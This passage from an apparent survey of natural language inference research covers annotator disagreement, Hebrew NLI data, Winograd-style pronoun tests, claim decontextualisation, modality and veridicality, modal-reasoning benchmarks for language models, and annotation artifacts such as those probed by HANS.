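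One premise mentions something that Nur Jahan, the wife of Jahangir, built for her father, who served as Mughal prime minister. The hypothesis is that her husband Jahangir served as Mughal prime minister. If both sentences are about the same holder of the office, the label is contradiction, because the premise gives that role to her father. If the two men could have served at different times, the label is neutral. Of the 100 annotators, 45 chose neutral, 31 contradiction and 24 entailment. Some of the 24 may have misread "who" in the premise as referring to Jahangir. Others may have been careless because the sentences share so many words.

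Three of MultiNLI's five annotators chose contradiction, two chose entailment and none chose neutral. The gold label is therefore contradiction, so a model that gives the larger panel's most common answer is marked wrong.

People can also agree on the event but disagree about which part of the premise the hypothesis addresses. In one pair, the premise is that magnet schools unfortunately began to undo desegregation in Charlotte, and the hypothesis is that desegregation was ending there "thanks to" those schools. Most annotators (81) compared the facts and chose entailment. Another 13 chose contradiction, possibly because they compared the attitudes, since "unfortunately" expresses regret and "thanks to" suggests approval.

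Researchers should interpret the vote shares differently in such cases. In another item, Sir James nods after someone calls a situation absurd, and 63 of 100 people accept that he thinks it's absurd. Each may think this likely but not certain, so the vote roughly reflects a probability. In the Nur Jahan item, people interpreted the sentences differently, and each may have been sure of the answer. A model that gives neutral a probability of 45% there would be predicting how people split between interpretations, and a user could learn little from that about how likely it is that Jahangir held the office. Jiang and de Marneffe note that the surrounding text would settle many questions of reference, but annotators never see it. They left open whether supplying it would improve agreement.

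### Neutral sentences from other documents

Keinan and Tsarfaty built a Hebrew inference corpus whose neutral pairs are of a kind that MultiNLI's procedure left out. They matched each premise with a sentence written for a different document, choosing from the most similar candidates below a set similarity limit, so the two sentences are on related topics but usually about different events. They made the entailment pairs from existing Hebrew data, such as articles with their summaries and questions with their answers.

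They then trained six language models on 15,000 pairs from a Hebrew translation of MultiNLI and tested them on the new corpus. The table shows how often each model called a neutral pair a contradiction.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DictaLM 3.0 (1.7 billion parameters) | 6% | 30% |
| DictaLM 3.0 (24 billion) | 14% | 30% |
| Hebatron | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 (12 billion) | 2% | 75% |
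| Qwen 3.6 (27 billion) | 3% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 3% | 59% |

The last three models scored highest before training, and their scores fell the most after it. Their accuracy at telling entailment from contradiction fell by only 2 to 11 points, so most of the drop was on the neutral label.

Keinan and Tsarfaty suggest that the training moved the models' boundary between neutral and contradiction, but did not test this explanation. Assuming that the premise and hypothesis describe the same event would produce the pattern. Suppose the premise is "The mayor opened a library in Haifa on Sunday" and the hypothesis, from another article, is "The mayor opened a school in Ashdod on Tuesday". The sentences conflict only if they must describe the same opening.

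The human annotators' results complicate this account. Two native Hebrew speakers were told to take both sentences as describing the same situation, to read a pronoun in the hypothesis as referring to something in the premise, and to choose neutral if several referents were possible. One still labelled 96% of the neutral items in a sample as neutral, and the other 94%. People can evidently assume a shared situation without treating every difference as a conflict, perhaps because one situation can include both a library and a school.

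The models may have learned the cruder rule that different details signal contradiction, because MultiNLI workers who gave the hypothesis a different place or date were usually trying to make it false. Flaws in the translation could also have contributed. Adding neutral pairs from separate documents to the training data would help distinguish these explanations. The models can learn to handle such pairs, since all six scored well on the Hebrew corpus after training on it.

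### Pronoun tests in the form of inference

Other tests cover only reference within a text. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque and colleagues developed in 2011, has 273 items that each contain an ambiguous pronoun. In a well-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Both readings are grammatical, so the reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases to choose between them.

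WNLI, one of the nine tasks in GLUE, turns sentences with an ambiguous pronoun into inference pairs. The premise is the original sentence, and the hypothesis replaces the pronoun with one of its possible referents. For example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" entails "The trophy is too big" but not "The suitcase is too big." There are only two labels, and always answering "not entailed" scores 65.1% on the test set.

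Many models did little better than that. HyperAI's *Natural Language Inference On Wnli*, a table of published results, lists 65.1% for SqueezeBERT and 69.2% for the smallest T5. BERT-large reached 71.9% after training on extra pronoun problems. FLAN, with 137 billion parameters, scored 74.6% with instructions alone and 70.4% with four examples in the prompt, but the test is so small that this drop amounts to a handful of items. The largest T5 had already passed 90% in 2019, before SqueezeBERT and FLAN came out.

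Critics objected that a model could pass Winograd tests by using superficial patterns. This led to WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 crowdsourced problems of the same kind. According to the *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025), it too proved easier for large language models than researchers had expected. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) notes that researchers often consider scores on such tests without looking at how a system handles ordinary text. A Winograd item has exactly two possible referents, one of which is right, while a real passage may have five or may not contain the right one.

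Recent results also depend on how long a model reasons. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) covers deictic words, such as "here" and "you", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where. It scores models by balanced accuracy, which gives each type of item equal weight. GPT-5-mini scored 31% at its lowest reasoning setting and 90% at its highest, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 44% with reasoning off and 86% with it on. Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 97% at every setting, but the paper lists it as the authoring model, so it may have had an advantage.

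### Claims that lose their antecedents

Programs that check generated text often split it into short claims and judge each one separately, which can make a clear sentence ambiguous. *WildClaims* (2025) gives the example "It was released in 2010", which is about the first iPad but doesn't name it. A checker cannot assign this hypothesis a meaningful label, because many documents describe something released in 2010.

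The usual remedy is decontextualisation, which means rewriting a claim so that it keeps its meaning without the surrounding text. A prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) allows a model to replace a pronoun, partial name or abbreviation only if the full form appears in the context. If more than one reasonable reading remains, the model must return "Cannot be decontextualized" instead of guessing.

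Replacing pronouns doesn't always help. *Enoki* (2026) introduced a system for finding errors in generated text. Adding a coreference program before the checking step raised the system's F1 score (which penalises both missed errors and false alarms) from 27.9 to 30.9 on RAGTruth, a collection in which errors often depend on references to earlier sentences. Results were slightly worse on two other collections, because their sentences more often named people and things explicitly, which left less to fix, and the program sometimes inserted the wrong antecedent.

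Names can be ambiguous too. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a generated biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson with the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986". If the program replaces "she" with "Ann Jansson", the checker may still accept evidence about another person of that name. As with the two boats, the checker has to decide whether the claim and the evidence are about the same individual. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" would probably be enough to identify her. Adding her date of birth and club would identify her more precisely, but then few documents would support the whole sentence.

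Gunjal and Durrett define a molecular fact as a claim that has only one interpretation on its own and adds as little as possible to achieve this. If *M* is the set of rewritten claims that stand alone with the original meaning, and *E*(*m*) is the set of documents that fully support the version *m*, the best choice is

*m*\* = argmax |*E*(*m*)| over all *m* in *M*.

To approximate this, they asked GPT-4 whether it knew of several people with the same name and which detail, such as a profession, would distinguish them. They used a second prompt to add that detail to the claim. They tested the method on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A judgement counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on a document about the right person.

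| Version of the claim | Average length | Accuracy on all claims | Accuracy on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original short claim | 7.6 words | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Rewritten with a simple prompt | 15.6 words | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Rewritten with the more cautious SAFE prompt | 9.9 words | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Molecular fact | 15.0 words | 74.7% | 38.8% |

The simple prompt gave the best overall accuracy, but often by adding more than necessary. In a sample of 25 claims, Gunjal and Durrett judged 52% of the molecular facts to be both clear and minimal, compared with 16% for the simple prompt and 24% for SAFE. The checker was also best at catching unsupported claims when they were written as molecular facts, but it still accepted about three in five of them.

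An unnecessary addition can make a checker reject a correct claim. In one example, "The album was released in 2018" becomes a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. If the evidence confirms the date but not that the album is a compilation, the rewritten claim fails. Gunjal and Durrett tested for this by generating evidence that left out the extra detail. Avoidable additions caused this failure in 1.7% of claims with the SAFE prompt and 9.6% with the simple one. The evidence was designed to expose the problem, so real documents might cause fewer failures.

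Newer systems usually produce claims that can stand alone. In *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), two language models judged the output of three systems and rated between 91% and 99% of the claims as self-contained. VeriScore, the system with the highest rates, sometimes made claims self-contained by adding information that was not in the source text. A checker may then reject a claim because of a detail that the original writer never included.

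## Modality, belief and commitment to what is said

"The boat may have sunk", "The captain believes that the boat sank" and "The captain knows that the boat sank" contain nearly the same clause, but only the third commits the speaker to the claim that the boat sank. Linguists call this property veridicality. A program that only compared words would find the hypothesis "The boat sank" almost intact in all three premises and would probably label all three as entailment.

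### Force and flavour

Modal verbs are one way to mention something without claiming it, and they are far more common in MultiNLI than in SNLI. Each has a force, which is possibility ("may", "might", "can") or necessity ("must", "have to"), and a flavour, which is the kind of consideration involved. "Ann may be in the office" is epistemic because it concerns what the speaker knows. "Visitors may park here" is deontic because it concerns what the rules allow, and "Ann can lift the piano" is about ability. Many modals have several flavours, so "Tom must be in bed by nine" can be a guess about his habits or an order from his parents.

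The standard account treats modals as quantifiers over possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. "Must" works like "every" and "might" works like "some", as Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, explain. Let *R*(*w*) be the set of worlds that the flavour picks out from the standpoint of world *w*. For an epistemic modal, these are the worlds that fit what the speaker knows. For a deontic one, they are the worlds in which everyone meets the actual requirements. Then:

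- "may *p*" is true in *w* if *p* is true in at least one world in *R*(*w*);
- "must *p*" is true in *w* if *p* is true in every world in *R*(*w*).

Suppose a museum charges an entrance fee and Tom climbs in through a window without paying. "Tom must pay" is true because he pays in every world where people obey the rules. But the actual world is not one of those worlds, and "Tom pays" is false. "Must pay" therefore doesn't entail "pays", and the label is neutral. In general, "must *p*" entails *p* only if *R*(*w*) always includes *w*.

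Linguists disagree about whether epistemic "must *p*" entails *p*. Suppose Ann notices wet umbrellas in the hall and concludes, "It must be raining." Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies argued in 2010 that her sentence entails that it is raining. If *R*(*w*) contains every world that fits what she knows, it has to contain the actual one, because nobody can know something false. On their view, "must" sounds weaker than "It is raining" only because it signals that she worked out the answer instead of looking outside. Others think the claim is weaker. In Daniel Lassiter's account, which *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* summarises, "must *p*" requires only that the probability of *p* is close to the maximum. Ann's sentence could then be true on a dry day when someone had hosed down the umbrellas. The dispute matters less under textual entailment, since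 a near-maximal probability is enough for a typical reader to accept the conclusion.

Possibility and necessity are linked through negation, much as "some" and "all" are. "It is not possible that Ann is home" means the same as "It is certain that Ann is not home". English wording sometimes obscures what the negation applies to. "You must not drive" bans driving, while "You do not have to drive" means only that driving is not required, so the second sentence neither entails nor contradicts the first.

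*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) discusses two well-known puzzles about the word "or". "You may travel to Japan or France" seems to permit either trip, but in standard deontic logic it doesn't entail "You may travel to Japan". In the same logic, "You must post the letter" entails "You must post the letter or burn it", an inference hardly anyone would accept. A test of modal reasoning therefore has to follow either the logic or ordinary readers' judgments in such cases.

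### Belief reports and presuppositions

A belief report attributes a commitment to someone else. A speaker who knows the gate is shut can truthfully say "The guard believes that the gate is open", but would mislead people by saying "The gate may be open", because "may" describes the speaker's information.

Verbs like "know", "realise" and "notice" are called factive because they present the clause that follows them as a fact. *Do You Know That Florence Is Packed with Visitors?*, by Jiang and de Marneffe, gives an example. If Mary asks "Do you know that Florence is packed with visitors?", listeners assume that she believes it is, but they don't assume this if she asks "Do you think that Florence is packed with visitors?"

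That fact is usually a presupposition, something the speaker takes for granted rather than asserts. The usual test is to put the sentence in a context that cancels ordinary entailments. For example, "Jane bought a red car" entails that she bought a car, but "Jane didn't buy a red car" doesn't. "Jane knows that it is snowing" entails that it is snowing, and "Jane doesn't know that it is snowing", "Does Jane know that it is snowing?" and "If Jane knows that it is snowing, she will wear boots" all still suggest that it is. Linguists say that the presupposed content projects.

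Projection can fail, however. De Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser point out in *The CommitmentBank* (2019) that a speaker can deny that it is snowing and then add that of course Jane doesn't know that it is snowing. An entailment label for the clause under a negated "know" is therefore correct only if nothing else in the text rules out that clause.

### Verbs that tell whether something happened

Other verbs, called implicatives, indicate whether an action took place. Their effect often depends on whether the sentence is negated. Following the linguist Lauri Karttunen, Ross and Pavlick (2019), in *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, describe each verb with a two-part signature. One part gives the verb's effect in an affirmative sentence, and the other its effect under negation. The table shows the labels that correspond to the signatures of six verbs.

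| Premise | Hypothesis | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann knew / did not know that the shop was open. | The shop was open. | entailment | entailment |
| Ann believed / did not believe that the shop was open. | The shop was open. | neutral | neutral |
| Ann managed / did not manage to lock the door. | Ann locked the door. | entailment | contradiction |
| Ann failed / did not fail to lock the door. | Ann locked the door. | contradiction | entailment |
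| Ann forgot / did not forget to lock the door. | Ann locked the door. | contradiction | entailment |
| Ann refused / did not refuse to lock the door. | Ann locked the door. | contradiction | neutral |

Take "Ann did not forget to lock the door", with the hypothesis "Ann locked the door".

1. Identify the construction. It is "forget to", not "forget that", which is factive.
2. Look up its signature. The action did not happen if the sentence is affirmative, and did happen if it is negated.
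3. Check what "not" applies to. Here it applies to "forget", so the negated half of the signature is the relevant one.
4. Compare the result with the hypothesis. Ann locked the door, so the label is entailment.

For the premise "Ann did not forget to lock the door", the hypothesis "Ann locked the door" would be an entailment, "Ann left the door unlocked" would be a contradiction, and "Ann locked the door twice" would be neutral. A classifier that used negation as a clue to contradiction, as the early MultiNLI models seemed to, would get the first pair wrong. The entailment is not completely secure, because some speakers would accept "Ann did not forget to lock the door. She left it open on purpose."

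### Conditionals and tense

"If the bridge is shut, Ann took the ferry" entails neither that the bridge is shut nor that Ann took the ferry. Introductory logic treats "if *p*, then *q*" as a material conditional, which is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. Holliday and colleagues note that almost all specialists reject this as an account of ordinary English. If it were right, "No student will fail if she studies hard" would entail that every student will study hard. This is because the sentence denies, for each student, that she will fail if she studies hard, and denying a material conditional means accepting that its "if" part is true.

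On the most popular alternative, "if" restricts which possible worlds are considered, so "if *p*, then *q*" is true if *q* holds in all the relevant worlds where *p* does. From "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was too", a reader who learns that Mary was there can infer that Sue was, and one who learns that Sue wasn't there can infer that Mary wasn't. A reader who learns only that Sue was there can't infer whether Mary was.

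This account also explains why making the "if" part more specific can break an inference. A match will light if someone strikes it, but it doesn't follow that it will light if someone soaks it in water and then strikes it. The usual classification of "if" as a downward context is only an approximation, because the more specific case may involve worlds that the original sentence was not about.

Tense determines the time a commitment applies to. "Ann knew that the shop was open" entails that it was open then, but the hypothesis "The shop is open" is neutral because the shop may have closed since. "The council will close the bridge" doesn't entail that the council has closed it. Ross and Pavlick adjusted the verbs in their hypotheses to match the tense of the premise, so they paired "He attempted to overcome the sensation" with "He overcame the sensation".

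### Why readers accept what the minister said

"The minister said taxes rose" does not strictly entail that taxes rose, because ministers can be mistaken or lie. Many readers will still accept that they did, since a minister is in a position to know and a writer who doubted the claim would normally have hinted at it. "The minister said taxes rose, but the official figures show a fall" uses the same verb but supports the opposite conclusion.

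Ross and Pavlick measured how far people's inferences go beyond what a sentence strictly means. They took 1,498 sentences from MultiNLI, covering 137 constructions such as "hope to" and "say that", and wrote a negated version of each. They paired both versions with the embedded clause, and three crowdworkers rated whether the clause was true on a scale from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). Even when the verb strictly implied neither that the clause was true nor that it was false, people tended to accept the clause after an affirmative sentence and reject it after a negated one. For example, given "The GAO has indicated that it is unwilling to compromise", about a US government auditor, the clause that it was unwilling scored 1.7. Raters also concluded from a sentence about visitors who prefer to linger in Formentera that the visitors do linger there (1.3).

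The signatures explained only about 11% of the variation in the ratings, and Ross and Pavlick concluded that people rely heavily on context. But the particular verb explained about 72%, which suggests that the signatures did poorly partly because they group verbs too coarsely. "Say" and "hope" have the same signature, though what someone said is usually better evidence of the truth than what they hoped.

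Trust in the source may not fully explain this tendency. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) describes the same tendency for sentences as bare as "Someone believed that something happened". That example is weak evidence, though, since "something happened" is nearly always true.

The CommitmentBank covers the harder case in which the verb is itself under negation, a modal, a question or "if". De Marneffe and colleagues collected 1,200 passages from the *Wall Street Journal*, British fiction and telephone conversations. For each passage, at least eight people rated how certain the speaker was that the clause embedded under the verb was true, on a scale from −3 to 3. The main analysis used 982 passages after the researchers removed those with non-epistemic modals.

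Factive verbs received higher ratings, but whether a verb was factive explained the ratings only about as well as whether its subject was "I", "you" or someone else. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, factivity scored 0.126, the person of the subject 0.124, tense 0.078 and the individual verb 0.228. Changing the subject can change what a sentence implies. "If I find out that Tom lied, I will tell you" leaves open whether Tom lied, while "If Ann finds out that Tom lied, she will be furious" suggests that he did.

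Ratings varied widely even for "know". All raters took the speaker of "Did you know that wasps lay their eggs in ladybirds" to be certain of the clause (3), but "How do you know the baby was born here?" averaged −0.25. In one telephone call, a speaker said "I don't know that you could require everyone" to do a year or two of service, and all eight raters gave −2, because in conversation this is a polite way of disagreeing. "I don't think" and "I don't believe" work the same way, although their signature makes the clause neutral. In about two thirds of the passages, raters disagreed about whether the speaker was committed to the clause.

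### What encoders learned about commitment

Ross and Pavlick also tested BERT after training it on MultiNLI without the pairs their sentences came from. They sorted the average human ratings into the three labels and used these labels, not the signatures, as the correct answers. The table shows BERT's accuracy for five of their eight groups of verbs.

| Example verbs | Sentences | Affirmative | Negated |
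|---|---|---|---|
| know that, realise that | 212 | 62% | 29% |
| manage to, begin to | 100 | 57% | 73% |
| forget to, fail to | 25 | 80% | 52% |
| refuse to, decline to | 55 | 93% | 2% |
| try to, hope to | 935 | 21% | 44% |
| All eight groups | 1,498 | 34% | 44% |

BERT exaggerated the human bias. When people leaned towards accepting the clause after "hope to" or "try to", BERT usually predicted entailment with more than 99% confidence. Its confidence scores still correlated with the human ratings, at 0.63 in affirmative sentences and 0.57 in negated ones, so it ranked the pairs much better than its accuracy suggests. The 52% for sentences like "Ann did not forget to lock the door" has a margin of error of about 20 points because there are so few such sentences.

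Ross and Pavlick showed that BERT used the main verb in its predictions. When they replaced a sentence's main verb with another that fitted the grammar, the predictions became similar to those for the new verb. Putting the new verb in the subordinate clause, where it should make no difference, generally had a smaller effect.

Jiang and de Marneffe (2019), in *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference*, turned the CommitmentBank into three-label pairs, which later became part of SuperGLUE. They kept only passages on which at least 80% of raters agreed, which left 556 pairs, only 37 of them neutral. BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 77.6%. Five simple rules did better, at 81.2%:

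1. a clause under a modal is entailed;
2. "I don't think", "I don't know" or "I don't believe" makes the clause a contradiction;
3. a factive verb makes it an entailment;
4. any other negation makes it a contradiction;
5. everything else is neutral.

The first rule is logically unsound, because "may" doesn't make a statement true. It works because more than half of the entailments in the training pairs involve a modal. The collection therefore also has shortcuts, even though nobody wrote its hypotheses to fit a label. Training on MultiNLI and then on the CommitmentBank raised BERT's score to 91.2%, compared with 98.9% for people. BERT's F1 score was 68.5 on the 47 test pairs that the rules got wrong and 89.4 on the rest. This training also lowered BERT's MultiNLI accuracy from 83.6% to 72.3%.

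Many inferences combine what a verb implies about its clause with ordinary word knowledge. "Someone realises that a boy is jumping into the water" entails "A kid is jumping into the water", because "realise" implies that the clause is true and every boy is a kid. The inference fails if "hopes" replaces "realises". In *SETI*, Fu and Frank (2023) tested whether six pretrained models, including BERT, RoBERTa and T5, could combine the two kinds of knowledge. They used two labels and 30 verbs, half of them veridical like "realise". In one version of the test, the training data contained only two of the four possible combinations.

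| Verb | The clause entails the hypothesis | The clause does not entail it |
|---|---|---|
| realise | entailment (training) | no entailment (test) |
| hope | no entailment (test) | no entailment (training) |

All six models scored about 50% on the unseen combinations. In the training pairs, either the verb or the relation between the clause and the hypothesis is enough to predict the label perfectly. In the test, a model that used only the verb would get the "hope" pairs right and the "realise" pairs wrong, and a model that ignored the verb would do the reverse, so either shortcut would produce this score.

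This training set was unfair by the standard that Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues proposed, because it contained nothing to rule out either shortcut. The failure was easy to correct once the researchers knew which combinations were missing. Adding two examples, one for each combination, greatly improved most of the models, though BERT needed more.

### Modal reasoning in large language models

Holliday and colleagues asked 29 language models whether a conclusion could be inferred from one or two premises. They wrote 20 versions of each inference with ordinary words and 20 with invented ones, such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled", so that knowledge of the world couldn't help. On inferences whose validity is undisputed, Llama 3.1 405B scored highest, at 89.5%, while GPT-4o scored 79.7% and Mistral 7B 49.2%, which is about chance. Asking the models to reason step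 by step brought the best ones to around 90%.

Most models correctly treated "might not" as equivalent to "not must". But almost all of them, including the best, accepted two clearly invalid inferences. They inferred from "The keys must be upstairs or downstairs" that either the keys must be upstairs or they must be downstairs, although the speaker may not know which. They also inferred that the keys might be in both places at once from the premises that the keys might be upstairs and that they might be downstairs.

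Some answers were also inconsistent. Suppose that if Fido is not inside, he must be outside, and that it is not the case that he must be outside. It doesn't follow that he is inside, because the second premise means only that he isn't certain to be outside. Many models accepted inferences of this form but rejected them when "he might not be" replaced "it is not the case that he must be", even though they treated the two phrases as equivalent elsewhere. Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models were overgeneralising the ordinary rule that "if *p*, then *q*" and "not *q*" together give "not *p*". Like people, the models rejected the inference about the soaked match, so they were not treating "if" as the material conditional.

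Ozeki and colleagues tested GPT-4o with no examples in the prompt, and it scored 84.2% on simple inferences about what is obligatory or permitted and 93.8% on those about what is certain or possible. The gap is hard to interpret because only the first set included the puzzles with "or". Some of the expected answers are also doubtful. GPT-4o was marked wrong for answering that "You must take care of your health" does not entail "You can choose to take care of your health", but "can choose to" suggests that the matter is optional, which the premise rules out. Its accuracy on obligations also fell from 94.0% to 72.3% when the sentences conflicted with common sense, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". This is a clearer weakness, because NLI requires treating the premise as true, however odd it is.

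*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports July 2026 results for newer models on 14,320 questions about "might", "must" and "probably". Its researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could. The main measure, the competence floor, is the lower of a model's accuracy on questions where the right answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those where it is "no". Random guessing scores 50%, and only nine of the 29 models did better.

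| Model | Valid conclusions accepted | Invalid conclusions rejected | Competence floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% | 67.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% | 45.5% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% | 9.5% |

The middle two columns cover questions without negation and are more informative than the floor, which also includes negated questions with debatable answers. For example, the premise that Savir might be at the party neither establishes nor rules out that he probably will be. Yet the benchmark's answer to whether it is false that he probably will be there is "yes", which treats a neutral conclusion as a contradiction. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% when asked whether a conclusion was valid or invalid, a format that avoids this problem.

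"Yes" is also an ambiguous answer to "Is it not correct that…?" Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid" to 17.5% when it used "not correct" or "not valid".

Some of the weaknesses of 2024 remained in 2026, at least when models answered without reasoning first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted about a third of the invalid conclusions, which were all stronger than their premises. They went from "might" to "probably", from "probably" to "certain", or from two separate probabilities to a joint one. If Savir and Ashwin each have a 60% chance of coming, independently of each other, the chance that both come is only 36%. A model that accepts the first two kinds of step would also accept a summary that drops its source's hedges. The benchmark doesn't include verbs like "forget to" and "refuse to", so it doesn't show whether newer models still have BERT's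 trouble with them.

Presuppositions inside "if" sentences are harder to score because theory and human judgement can differ. In "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up", the presupposition is that he has a sister. But a reader of "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" might conclude only that he has a wetsuit if he dives. In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 90 such sentences to 120 people and four models, and had them rate from 0 to 7 how likely it was that the person in the sentence had the sister, wetsuit or other thing mentioned.

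According to the theory behind the study, readers take the presupposition as simply true when the "if" clause is irrelevant, so their ratings should be higher. People instead gave lower ratings to sentences such as "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit". GPT-5's ratings fit the theory, averaging 5.83 when the "if" clause was relevant and 6.53 when it was not. Azin and colleagues suspect that its ratings depended on the word "her" and not on relevance, since it gave the same rating whether the sentence was about a coffee drinker or a scuba diver. Qwen 2.5 7B's ratings agreed best with people's, but its explanations met the fewest of the study's criteria for sound reasoning. People may also have been responding to something other than the presupposition, since a sentence that links coffee to a wetsuit is odd enough to make a reader doubt all of it.

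## Getting the label right without the inference

MultiNLI, like the CommitmentBank, has patterns that a model can exploit, some of which reveal the label without the premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) calls these patterns annotation artifacts because they come from the way people wrote the examples. Samuel Bowman, who had helped create both SNLI and MultiNLI, was a co-author.

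### Clues in the hypothesis

Artifacts arise when workers have to write sentences to fit a label and fall back on habits that save time. They can add "not" to make a sentence false, add a reason that the premise doesn't mention to write one that might be true, or swap a precise word for a vaguer one to write a true one. One SNLI premise describes a woman on a loading dock selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. Its three hypotheses are that there are at least three people on the dock (entailment), that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family (neutral), and that she is not taking money for them (contradiction). Each is a reasonable answer, but if many workers write this way, "at least", "to help" and "not" become clues to the label.

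The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits, because workers used "animal", "outdoors" and purpose clauses the way SNLI's sample answers did.

To measure how much the clues reveal, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple text classifier, on the hypotheses and their labels alone. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, 53.9% on MultiNLI's matched half and 52.3% on the mismatched half, while always choosing the most common label scored 34% to 35%. These scores include lucky guesses. If the classifier could tell the label for a share *f* of the pairs and guessed the rest, its accuracy would be *f* + (1 − *f*)/3, so *f* is about half for SNLI and 31% for matched MultiNLI. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Adam Poliak and colleagues also found that a classifier without premises clearly beat always choosing the most common label on six of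 ten datasets.

Gururangan and colleagues ranked the clues by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [*p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) × *p*(label))].

The table gives some of the words that scored highest for each label.

| Label | MultiNLI | SNLI | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|---|
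| entailment | some, something, sometimes, various | outdoors, instrument, animal | replacing a specific term or number with a vaguer one |
| neutral | because, popular, many | tall, sad, favorite | adding a cause or a descriptive detail |
| contradiction | no, never, nothing | nobody, sleeping, cat | denying the premise or naming something incompatible with it |

No single word reveals the label of many MultiNLI hypotheses. "Because", for example, appears in only 4.1% of the neutral training hypotheses, so a classifier has to combine many small clues. Phrases can be more revealing. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found in *HypoNLI* that 92% of MultiNLI's training hypotheses with "There are no" are contradictions, and 79% of those with "the most popular" are neutral. Length also helps predict the label, more in SNLI than in MultiNLI. About half of SNLI's hypotheses with at least 12 words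 are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer words are entailments.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. ESIM, trained on full MultiNLI pairs, scored 74.1% on the matched pairs overall, 86.2% on the easy ones and 59.3% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that models like ESIM rely heavily on artifacts. The gap fits that conclusion, but the hard pairs may also be difficult for other reasons, since a contradiction without an obvious clue such as "not" may be subtler.

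Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts do not make any individual example wrong. "Animal" is a clue to entailment partly because every dog is an animal, a fact a model should learn. But each label has too many examples of the same few kinds, and deleting the easy pairs doesn't necessarily solve this problem. If someone removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would remain in entailed and neutral hypotheses and become a clue to those labels instead.

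Liu and colleagues tried a version of this remedy on MultiNLI. They removed training pairs whose hypotheses contained phrases strongly tied to one label, and compared the result with removing the same number of pairs at random. The accuracy of InferSent, a pre-BERT model, rose from 53.4% to 59.7% on pairs whose phrases suggested the wrong label, but fell from 92.7% to 80.9% on pairs whose phrases suggested the right one. Its overall accuracy fell slightly.

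### Overlap between the two sentences

A model can also use the premise without making the inference. "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge", but a program that only checked whether the premise contained the hypothesis's words would label the pair as entailment. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test called HANS for three shortcuts of this kind. They also counted the MultiNLI training pairs that support or contradict each shortcut.

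| Shortcut: accept the hypothesis if it is… | Premise | Wrongly accepted hypothesis | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
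| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

Each shortcut is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap. A model may not learn much even from the 261 contradicting pairs. In 133 of them the premise has a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could label them correctly with a second shortcut based on negation.

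HANS has 30,000 pairs, generated from 30 templates and labeled entailment or non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including SPINN, which combines words according to the sentence's grammar. All four scored at least 93% on the entailed pairs for each shortcut. The last three columns give their accuracy on the non-entailed pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

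| Model | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT averaged 16% on lexical overlap, but its accuracy varied with sentence structure. It got 39% right when the premise joined two nouns with "and", but none when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Crowdworkers also found HANS difficult, averaging 76%, but they did equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so their errors don't come from the same shortcuts.

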